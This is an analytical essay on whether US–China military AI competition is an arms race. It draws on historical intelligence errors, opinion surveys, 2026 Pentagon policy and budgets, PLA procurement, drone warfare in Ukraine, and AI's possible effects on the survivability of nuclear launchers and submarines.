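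American analysts read Chinese companies in a similar way. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, treats China's advanced AI models as a national security threat, partly on the grounds that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". American analysts probably have better reason for this view, because China's strategy of military-civil fusion openly encourages the PLA to work with civilian companies, as CSET describes. Analysts in both countries treat every impressive model released by the other side's companies as evidence about its armed forces, whether or not those forces have used it.

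### Errors in both directions

The original Sputnik moment led to one of the best-known intelligence errors of the Cold War, the second in a few years. The first began in 1955, when the Soviet air force flew what looked like a large fleet of new heavy bombers past foreign guests at an air show near Moscow. It had apparently sent some of the same aircraft round more than once. American intelligence estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build and forecast a force of several hundred by the end of the decade. Congress voted extra money for the US Air Force. The Soviet Union built far fewer bombers than forecast, as photographs from U-2 spy planes gradually showed.

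Fears of a missile gap followed. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach America, but not how many it would build. Some American forecasts put the Soviet force at hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped bring the official estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number seems to have been about four.

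An action-reaction model can fit these episodes, since overestimates push both arsenals up, but the missile gap is also a problem for it. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and his government sped up its own missile programmes in early 1961. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap. If the build-up had been only a response to the estimate, it should have shrunk when the estimate did. Instead the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which suggests that much of the pressure to build came from inside the country.

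Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, found that the Pentagon had usually underestimated Soviet deployments, although many people in the early 1970s believed that it routinely exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove the arms race. In a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*, he compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Its deployments of long-range missiles and bombers usually exceeded the forecasts, often by a lot. One explanation is that American officials thought a modest force was enough to deter an attack and expected Soviet leaders to agree, which would also be mirror imaging, but of a kind that made the threat look smaller.

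If Wohlstetter was right, exaggerated fear cannot explain what the United States built in those years. The United States may still have been responding to the Soviet Union, since a state can respond to a threat that it underestimates. In Richardson's model, an underestimate weakens the response. In the earlier invented example, the two states settle at about 3.3 units of arms instead of 5 if each underestimates the other by a third, and at 10 if each overestimates the other by a third. An overestimate therefore changes the arsenals more than an underestimate of the same size.

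Wohlstetter was counting missiles and bombers, which is easier than judging what equipment can do. American analysts sometimes overestimated the capabilities of Soviet equipment. In the 1960s some of them could see the radars and launchers of an air-defence system near Tallinn, in Soviet-occupied Estonia, but mistook it for a defence against ballistic missiles. Fear of such defences was one of the arguments for putting several warheads on each American missile.

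Judging a rival's AI is closer to the Tallinn problem than to counting bombers. In the 1960s, American analysts could see new Soviet defence sites near Tallinn but disagreed about whether they were built to shoot down aircraft or missiles. Photographs had ended the mistaken belief in bomber and missile gaps because analysts could count the weapons in them. Nobody has an equivalent way to observe software, so a mistaken belief about a rival's AI could last much longer.

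### What people want when a rival is building

Surveys can isolate how people respond to a rival's actions from how they judge what the rival is doing, because the researcher tells them what it is doing. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports on a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults. In it, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% were opposed. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them, and strong support roughly doubled, from 12% to 25%.

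In Richardson's terms, this suggests that the American public reacts to a rival's build-up by wanting one too. The 14-point rise is large, but nearly half the public remained unpersuaded. Part of the rise may come from how the question was asked, since people who have just given one answer can take a new condition as a hint to change it. The question was also only about a rival that builds, so support might not fall by the same amount if Americans learned that a rival had stopped.

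A rival's behaviour is only one influence on public support for military AI. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues used the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in nine countries (the United States, China, Taiwan and six in Europe). They asked about six lethal and non-lethal uses of military AI at three levels of automation. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The best predictor of overall support for military AI was believing that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Europeans who distrusted Russia also tended to support military AI more.

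The researchers had expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive, but found that they were more supportive. They suggest that some people who think AI is dangerous want their own side to have it. That would worry anyone who hopes warnings about AI will encourage restraint, but the finding is a correlation, and the survey did not test the explanation directly.

Public support for autonomous weapons may depend less on who the enemy is than one would expect. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support did not differ significantly between scenarios where the opponent was a terrorist group and those where it was an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect support, and Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.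 Both imagined opponents were hostile, however, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a rival whose intentions are unclear.

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether people overlook how threatening their own country's defensive moves look to the other side. People in both countries did, and the tendency was stronger in China. Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they wanted, often towards escalation rather than cooperation. Imagining the rival's view may make someone who already believes the rival is hostile feel surer that it is about to act.

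Evidence on the effect of perspective-taking is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses survey and experimental data from the two countries, finds that perspective-taking reduced the desire to escalate, while nationalism was associated with more hawkish views throughout. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, so the published result deserves more weight, but the conflicting findings are a reason not to treat either effect as settled.

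### Officers and officials

Military officers are closer than the public to the people who set force requirements. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes two experiments that Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran in October 2023 on officers at the army and naval war colleges. He divided the officers into five groups. Four groups read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, overseen by either humans or machines. The fifth read a scenario that left these details out. All the officers then rated their trust and support from one to five.

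The officers disliked strategic AI under machine oversight most. Their trust was 18.8% lower than in the fifth group, and their support was 18.3% lower. Trust in strategic AI under human oversight was 10.5% lower than in the fifth group. The officers were more willing to support machine-supervised AI on the battlefield, although they did not trust it to the same degree. Officers who thought the United States had to adopt AI because other countries were doing so, or risk losing an arms race, tended to trust the technology more. Lushenko did not assign this belief at random, so it may not be the cause of their greater trust. Officers who already trust AI may be quicker to worry about going without it.

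In the other experiment, which Lushenko described for the Modern War Institute at West Point, nearly 100 officers each rated nine randomly generated scenarios. A lack of oversight lowered their trust in AI even in scenarios where China or Russia was adopting it too. The experiment measured trust, while the Gallup poll measured support, so the results don't show that officers are more cautious than the public. An officer who distrusts a system may still want to buy it, as the battlefield result in the first experiment shows. Neither sample was representative of American officers, and neither experiment was about nuclear weapons.

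In psychological terms, results like these may apply to decision-makers more than critics assume. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each pairing a result from political elites with one from the public, and found that scholars overstate the differences between the two groups. Many gaps in attitudes came from who the elites were rather than from their expertise.

Poll respondents and officials differ less from each other than their situations do. Gallup's respondents could take it as given that another country was developing AI weapons. Officials have to decide whether to believe it, using secret intelligence, and their careers depend on the answer. They also usually decide in groups. In an experiment by Wayne and colleagues, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information arrived.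 A committee that decides early that a rival is determined to win may therefore be slow to notice if the rival holds back. Even the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey of practitioners recorded what they think, not how they act on a disputed report.

Public opinion might still limit what officials do, but only if they know what it is. In seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, covering 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite and 13,687 members of the public, Kertzer and colleagues found that the elites consistently thought the public more isolationist than it was. Advisers may have more influence. Jost and colleagues studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and found that presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. The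 same ambiguous tender for robot dogs could therefore lead to different decisions depending on which advisers interpret it.

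## How beliefs about rivals shape decisions on military AI

*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 RAND study for the US Air Force, recorded a fear that still drives American policy, that a country that restrains itself while its rivals do not will end up at a disadvantage. The researchers also took the technology's dangers seriously, and recommended exploring ways to reduce the risks with China and Russia while the Air Force prepared for wars in which AI is everywhere. The same fear appears in the main American documents of 2026, but officials have now decided that the dangers are worth accepting.

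### Two American documents

Pete Hegseth runs the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War. In the AI strategy it sent to its senior leaders on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told them to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

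Hegseth set deadlines based on this belief. He wants the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" is to meet every month and can waive any requirement that is not in law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible barriers. One of his seven lead projects is to develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI could lose funding.

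Hegseth names no rival state in the strategy. He claims that the United States already leads its adversaries, and he attributes the pace of the race to American companies. The military has to adopt each new model within 30 days, so it is mostly keeping up with its own suppliers. In Richardson's terms, this looks more like grievance, a push to arm that would exist regardless of the rival's weapons, than like a reaction to those weapons. But the strategy has a classified annex, and Hegseth may have been more specific about China there.

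President Trump put more weight on rivals in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026). He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy, while competitors kept deploying AI and autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He did not name the competitors or give an example. He also told the intelligence agencies to prioritise the study of foreign AI, but he did not make faster adoption depend on their findings.

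The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, controllable and tested, and it holds commanders responsible for lawful use. Foreign governments can read these requirements but cannot see how the Pentagon will weigh them against the order to go faster.

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and told him to review it every year after that. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that the last revision, in January 2023, kept a requirement for people who authorise or operate such weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them, and noted that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

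Pentagon officials do not always describe the directive accurately. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that one official cited it when saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack. A Chinese analyst who noticed the difference could reasonably distrust both versions.

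In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published some evidence on how carefully the Pentagon is building these systems. It surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

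These findings fit the models of races to be first, but only weakly support them. Ten officials are a small sample, some of the projects were at an early stage, and a team that has identified a risk may just be doing its job. The office had been allowed to hire ten people since 2023, so its staffing problem probably began before Hegseth's strategy.

### The money

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, includes $53.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that oversees drones and other uncrewed systems. The group received $225.9 million the year before, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The request is about 237 times larger, but that ratio exaggerates the change because the request gathers all the department's uncrewed programmes under one heading for the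 first time. The group would also have up to five years to spend the money. Counter-drone weapons bring the total to more than $70 billion, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

The group took over from Replicator, a programme launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, presented Replicator as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Replicator is probably the clearest case of an American autonomous programme with a named rival, but it was a response to China's forces as a whole, not specifically to Chinese AI.

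Almost everything else in the budget was going up too. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists requests for $413.1 billion in procurement and $343.7 billion in research and development. The Service calculated that the Pentagon's total request of $1.45 trillion was 44% more than it got in 2026. Even if all of the Autonomous Warfare Group's increase were new money, it would account for only about 12% of the total rise.

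Congress has not agreed to most of this funding. According to Breaking Defense (2026), most of the group's money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party pass budget measures through the Senate with a simple majority. The Pentagon sought $350 billion through reconciliation. The Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* notes that the $350 billion includes large sums for autonomous weapons, AI, munitions and factories, but only small additions for nuclear weapons.

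The budget resolution that the House of Representatives passed in July would allow at most $60 billion, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A stopgap law then held spending at 2026 levels until 11 December and barred the Pentagon from starting new programmes. In November the Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that convenes in January 2027. By early December reconciliation seemed to have reached a dead end, according to headlines alongside Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

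A budget request is therefore poor evidence of what a country will build, because a department risks little by asking. What officials would give up is better evidence. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reported in June that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had said that if the extra money did not come, the department would consider how many expensive traditional weapons to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones. His remark may have been partly a warning to Congress. Three days before that report, Senator Mitch McConnell had told a hearing that another reconciliation bill was "not an option", according to Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*.

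### What the PLA has asked for

The best public evidence on what China's armed forces want from AI is CSET's February 2026 study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, which reviews thousands of unclassified requests to suppliers that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests cover most of what an army does to find an enemy and decide how to strike, including command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They don't show what suppliers delivered, and they leave out whatever the PLA buys in secret.

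The PLA's requests came before Hegseth's strategy and the $53.6 billion request, so they cannot be a reaction to either. They could be a reaction to earlier American programmes, such as the Third Offset or the Pentagon's long effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services in one network. Some of what the PLA asked for closely resembles that network. But any army whose sensors produce more data than its staff can handle would want software to sort it, so the similarity is weak evidence that the PLA was reacting to the American programme.

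Chinese official statements support more than one explanation for the country's military build-up. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries and greatly increasing its military spending. It also wrote that war was moving towards "intelligent" forms and that the PLA was still far behind the world's leading militaries. A state could want to catch up because of a rival's actions or because warfare is changing and its forces lag behind, and a government has an obvious motive to blame its build-up on someone else.

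China's published defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Growth this steady looks more like a long-term plan than a series of reactions, and Xi Jinping had set a goal in 2017 for the PLA to be fully modern by 2035 and "world-class" by mid-century. However, the PLA could have moved a lot of money into AI in response to the United States without changing the total.

Americans have become more certain about what China is doing than this evidence justifies. Rendall and colleagues describe a narrative in the United States that an AI race is already under way. In 2024, for example, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, which is compatible with the PLA wanting AI to track ships.

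### The effect of the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have more urgent reasons to automate. Both rely on small explosive drones that a pilot steers by radio, and each jams the other's signals. A drone that loses its signal in the last few hundred metres usually misses. Developers have responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

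This is a direct case of action and reaction, but the armies are reacting to jamming rather than to a rival's AI. An army would want drones that can resist jamming even if its enemy had no AI. Some units instead steer drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming and needs no autonomy. Each side also has far better information about the other than peacetime rivals do, because it can recover and take apart the other's crashed drones.

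The war in Ukraine has influenced the United States. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring cheap drones and robots into all the services. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the decision to the high cost of traditional weapons and to the use of drones in Ukraine, where they cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. The recent fighting with Iran also showed the value of cheap drones. Benjamin Jensen, an expert on future war, told Task & Purpose that drones costing $100,000 had destroyed radars worth millions.

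The approved mission of the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command includes "winning the cost exchange", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. This means making the enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs. Jervis similarly asked how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar spent on attack. If cheap drones are expensive to stop, they give attackers an advantage and neighbours a reason to worry. The memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

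In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue more generally that smaller wars probably speed up competition in military AI between great powers, because such wars are public tests of new systems and spread knowledge of them. They point to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which already exchange what they learn. The authors are confident only about the direction of the effect and make no claim about its size. Whether faster competition makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

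There are limits to what can spread. Kempkey and colleagues find that groups such as Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, have so far gained human skill from war zones rather than AI. Small drones built for trenches a few kilometres apart would also be less useful across the Pacific. Owen West and Max Strasiser, the two officials setting up the American command, accept that forces in the Pacific and Europe need different equipment, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

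### Reactions and other causes

States that learn from the same war can build up together without reacting to each other. Each possible cause of a build-up should leave different evidence:

| Cause | Evidence to expect | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a rival | Programmes grow after news of the rival's forces, and shrink when estimates of them fall | The Pentagon aimed Replicator at China. No recent fall in estimates has tested the other half. |
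| Technical opportunity | Armed forces adopt AI soon after companies release it, even without a serious rival | Hegseth set a 30-day target, and Chinese contractors built PLA tools on DeepSeek's models. |
| Domestic industry | Spending protects factories and suppliers, whatever the threat | The Pentagon plans its drone orders partly to keep production lines open. |
| Service rivalry | Each service or command wants its own version | Every American service will have its own branch of the new command. |
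| General modernisation | AI spending rises along with everything else | The Pentagon asked for a 44% increase overall. |

The American evidence for domestic causes is fairly strong. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the Autonomous Warfare Group would spend heavily on drones at first and then cut back, to keep factories working without overproducing. The Department of War (2026) presented the $350 billion request as a way to reverse decades of neglect of the defence industry, munitions, and air and space forces. Companies selling AI have also benefited. The Army gave the software firm Salesforce a ten-year contract worth up to $5.6 billion, which Inkstick mentions in a critique of the January strategy.

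Military organisations also have their own interests. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, announced its own autonomous warfare command months before Hegseth announced a national one. Its stated purposes were fighting drug trafficking groups and helping regional partners, which have little to do with Chinese AI. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the office planning the national command can recommend moving money between services, but the services will probably keep most of the funds and purchasing. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component of the national command.

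None of this rules out reciprocity. The Pentagon wants open production lines partly because it expects that a war with China would use up weapons quickly. But officials may choose whichever justification Congress likes best, so even a document that names China does not prove that China was the reason for a decision.

The timing of a military programme is better evidence of whether it responds to a rival than the reasons officials give, but it can also mislead. A programme that began before a rival's cannot be a response to it, although it could be a response to something its planners expected the rival to do. Matching capabilities are weaker evidence because both sides can copy the same commercial technology, and because a real reaction may look different from what provoked it, as when one side answers ships with drones. The most convincing evidence would be an internal requirement that changed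 after a new intelligence estimate. Historians have such records for the 1960s, but nobody outside government has them for military AI.

Congress may be inadvertently testing whether the PLA is reacting to American forces or following its own plan. If Congress refuses most of the money for autonomous systems, American deployments will fall well short of what was planned. The PLA should then slow down after some delay if it is reacting to those deployments, and carry on if it is following its own plan. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the PLA might react to the ambition of the request instead of the amount Congress approves.

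The evidence so far suggests that beliefs about rivals affect how much risk American officials will accept more than they affect what those officials buy. Commercial AI and recent wars explain the choice of equipment quite well, but not why speed should take priority over reliability. Hegseth and Trump both justify that priority by pointing to adversaries.

### Whether this is an arms race

Hegseth writes of "the AI arms race" in his strategy. Justin Haner and Denise Garcia had already applied the term "arms race" to autonomous weapons in a 2019 article that identified the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the leaders. Kempkey and colleagues also think that arms-race dynamics are already observable.

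In a 2021 article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre argued that the competition in military AI was not an arms race. He said an arms race requires rivalry to make spending grow unusually fast, and that spending on military AI was too small to qualify. He cited an estimate of $5 billion for the Pentagon's AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He also thought that because AI is a general-purpose technology, adopting it was more like adopting computers or engines than competing to build battleships. Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous, because fear of falling behind could lead states to field unsafe systems.

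The political scientist Heather Roff objected to the phrase "AI arms race" in *The frame problem*, a 2019 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She argued that AI is not a weapon and that countries compete over it for many non-military reasons. She also worried that the phrase could help create the rivalry it describes, because a government that thinks it is in an arms race will interpret a rival's civilian research as preparation for war and see cooperation as a mistake.

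Scharre's point about spending is now somewhat weaker. The $53.6 billion request is nearly 4% of the Pentagon's total, although much of it would pay for airframes, motors and explosives rather than AI, and Congress may not approve it. The rest of his argument is stronger, since the fastest growth is in areas where the armed forces can adapt civilian products.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. If an arms race only requires each side to be responding partly to the other, American and Chinese military AI probably qualifies. PLA strategists studied the Third Offset and built on its ideas, and the Pentagon designed Replicator with China in mind. If an arms race requires rivalry to be the main cause of unusually fast growth, nobody has yet shown that this is one. Roff's warning applies under either definition, because officials who use the term "arms race" usually mean that their country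 should speed up.

### Reasons to hold back without an agreement

A state may decide not to build a weapon because the weapon is bad for its owner. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state that builds alone gets 4, compared with 3 from joint restraint, and each state gets 1 if both build. Now suppose that the system is unreliable and lowers the payoff of any state that builds it by 2. Building then yields 2 if the rival holds back, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint, and −1 if the rival builds, which is less than the 0 from holding back alone. Each state does better by holding back in both cases, so neither needs a promise from the other. With these payoffs, this is true for any reduction greater than 1. Hegseth's claim about imperfect alignment amounts to a judgement that the reduction is smaller.

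Chinese experts also doubt the reliability of military AI. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET report, and found authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. Restraint based on such doubts does not depend on trusting a rival, but it may end as soon as the technology improves, and a rival may mistake it for weakness.

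Commanders also want to keep control of their weapons. China's Communist Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, which gives it a reason to be wary of weapons that act without orders. American officials have a similar worry about suppliers. Trump's memorandum requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Without such a guarantee, the Pentagon has reason to keep even a system that works well out of important missions.

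Law can slow a state down even without a treaty on AI. Most countries accept a duty to check that new weapons can comply with the law of war, and the United States carries out such reviews as a matter of policy. Software makes these reviews harder because an update can later change how a weapon behaves. A new model every 30 days leaves lawyers and testers little time. Under the June memorandum, commanders remain responsible for the result.

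Allies are another constraint. One of the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI calls for work with allies on shared norms. Fully autonomous lethal force was very unpopular in Jungherr and colleagues' survey, so an allied government might refuse to join an operation that used such weapons, or to let them operate from its territory. Because the United States needs bases in Europe and Asia, a refusal could harm it more than using a slower weapon would. China has fewer allies, so it is less exposed to this risk.

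Cost can be a reason to buy drones or to wait. Cheap drones appeal to planners because they could replace expensive aircraft, but thousands of them still need storage, repairs, spare parts and trained crews, and they can become obsolete within months when an enemy learns to jam them. A government that waits may get better drones for less money, provided it does not have to fight in the meantime. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has called for a national security policy that does not need a defence budget above $1 trillion. That would be a substantial act of restraint, and Smith does not make it conditional on China's actions.

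## How AI could push nuclear powers to build more

A government that decides not to buy AI weapons still has to consider its rivals' AI, because that AI may threaten weapons the government already owns. If the government fears that a rival's software can find its hidden missiles, it may build more missiles without wanting an arms race.

### Finding mobile missiles

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026), Paul Bracken of Yale compares this tracking to the way car insurers monitor drivers. American insurers give a discount to drivers who install a phone app that records where they go, how fast they accelerate and whether they stop at stop signs. The insurer learns each customer's driving pattern and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken thinks armed forces can now follow missile launchers in a similar way by combining satellites, drones, hacked phones and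 computer vision. A launcher has to leave its garage, use roads that can bear its weight and meet its support vehicles, so software that learned its habits might predict where to look next.

Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one missile each. An attacker has a 50% chance of finding each launcher and an 80% chance of destroying any it finds, so on average it destroys 40 and 60 survive. If better software raises the chance of finding each launcher to 90%, the attacker destroys 72 and only 28 survive. The country would need about 214 launchers for 60 to survive, so it might respond by building more.

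| Chance of finding each launcher | Survivors out of 100 | Launchers needed for 60 to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 100 |
| 70% | 44 | 136 |
| 90% | 28 | 214 |
| 100% | 20 | 300 |

Later improvements in tracking increase the number of launchers the owner needs by more than earlier ones do. Going from 50% to 70% adds 36 launchers, and going from 70% to 90% adds another 78. The attacker may want more weapons too, because finding 90% of 214 launchers gives it about 193 targets instead of 90.

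Better tracking could also let the attacker use conventional weapons instead of nuclear ones, as in Pranay Vaddi's example of the launcher in a forest. Vaddi added on ChinaTalk that the United States might then eventually need a smaller nuclear force, which could help arms control. This would probably not reassure the country that owns the launchers, because a conventional attack on its missiles would be just as disarming, and it might think the United States more willing to carry one out.

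Decoys are a cheaper response than new launchers. Suppose the owner keeps its 100 launchers and adds 100 decoys that the attacker's software cannot tell from the real ones. The attacker finds 180 vehicles but has only 90 weapons. It aims about half of them at decoys, so it destroys 36 launchers and 64 survive. The attacker can cancel this gain by buying another 90 weapons.

A nuclear power could also plan to fire as soon as it detects an attack, before it loses anything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better tracking would push nuclear powers towards this hair-trigger alert and make them take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. This change would not show up in warhead counts.

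In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, points out that after finding a state's mobile launchers, an attacker would still have to track them all at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. A launcher travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. If a nuclear weapon destroys launchers within 3 km, the attacker would need about 44 weapons to cover that circle. If its weapons arrived in five minutes, one or two would be enough. Roads and terrain would reduce the larger number, but however good the attacker's software is, a state gains a lot of protection by keeping its launchers far inland, where weapons take longer to reach them.

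### Finding submarines

The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, so it would have the most to lose if AI made submarines easy to find. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, describes two ways of protecting nuclear-armed submarines. American submarines patrol alone over tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, so a searcher hardly knows where to begin. Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect and leave from ports near American allies, so they stay in seas close to home, such as the South China Sea and the Barents Sea, where their own ships, aircraft and attack submarines can protect them. Naval officers call these areas bastions. Owen Cote, an expert on submarine warfare, wrote in a 2019 article that undersea geography partly determines what navies can do.

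AI could help find submarines in narrow passages they have to use. Horowitz gives the example of sensors placed in advance between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to train software to track submarines better than people can.

Submarines are hard to find because searchers mostly have to listen for them. Passive sonar picks up sound from a submarine's machinery and propeller, but the sea is noisy and the noise keeps changing. Software that responds to fainter sounds also raises more false alarms, and Stefanick argues that no algorithm can fully escape this trade-off. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, so active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, has become more important. But submarines have coatings that absorb some of the sound. Global warming may also be making the search harder.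 *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that the range at which sonar can detect a submarine is shrinking in most of the areas it examines.

Experts disagree about how long nuclear-armed submarines can stay hidden. The Australian National University's *Will Science and Technology Make the Oceans Transparent?* (2020) concluded that their advantages were "likely to evaporate" over about 30 years. Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. Sanchez expects the improvement to be gradual and thinks a serious threat to the submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. His conclusion seems better founded for the next ten or fifteen years, because it is more recent and passed peer review. Neither forecast can rule out an unexpected discovery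 later.

According to Asia Times, Chinese articles that may have had state approval claim that a detection system would cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London replied that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how particular submarines sound. In March 2026, Horowitz told a US congressional commission that China's Transparent Oceans programme showed the ambition to challenge American undersea power but not yet the capacity.

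The technology also helps the submarines' owners. Stefanick expects sensors and underwater drones to protect bastions before they can threaten distant submarines, because a navy can install and repair equipment more easily near its own coast. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send into bastions, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

### How good a first strike would have to be

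An attacker that leaves 28 of 100 missiles intact has not disarmed its enemy, since 28 missiles could destroy 28 cities. Even if the attacker improved to a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, it would have only about a 37% chance of destroying all 100, assuming each attempt were independent of the others.

But the attempts would probably not be independent, because the same software would find every launcher. If a method had a 90% chance of finding and destroying the whole force and a 10% chance of failing completely, each launcher would also have a 90% chance of being destroyed. If the attempts were independent, that same 90% chance per launcher would give the attacker only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of destroying all of them. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker's errors are independent or shared across launchers, and the attacker cannot test this properly without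 starting a war.

Deception adds to an attacker's doubts. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist argues that AI could have a huge effect on nuclear deterrence even if retaliatory forces stay safe, partly because AI is useful for hiding and misleading. He imagines "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025) describes in a review as systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. An attacker that gathers more data also gives its enemy more places to plant false data. For instance, a country could study which images a rival's software mistakes for launchers and build decoys that resemble them.

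Geist's argument gives good reason to doubt that AI will make hidden forces visible. It doesn't show that AI makes nuclear rivals safer overall, because a state that fills its rival's sensors with false signals in a crisis could also cause a false warning of attack.

Some analysts think a big enough lead in AI would overcome these obstacles. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead could end the near-certainty of retaliation that has deterred a first strike since the late 1950s. This scenario would require a lead over an enemy that is trying to hide, and a leader confident enough in untested software to risk dozens of cities on it.

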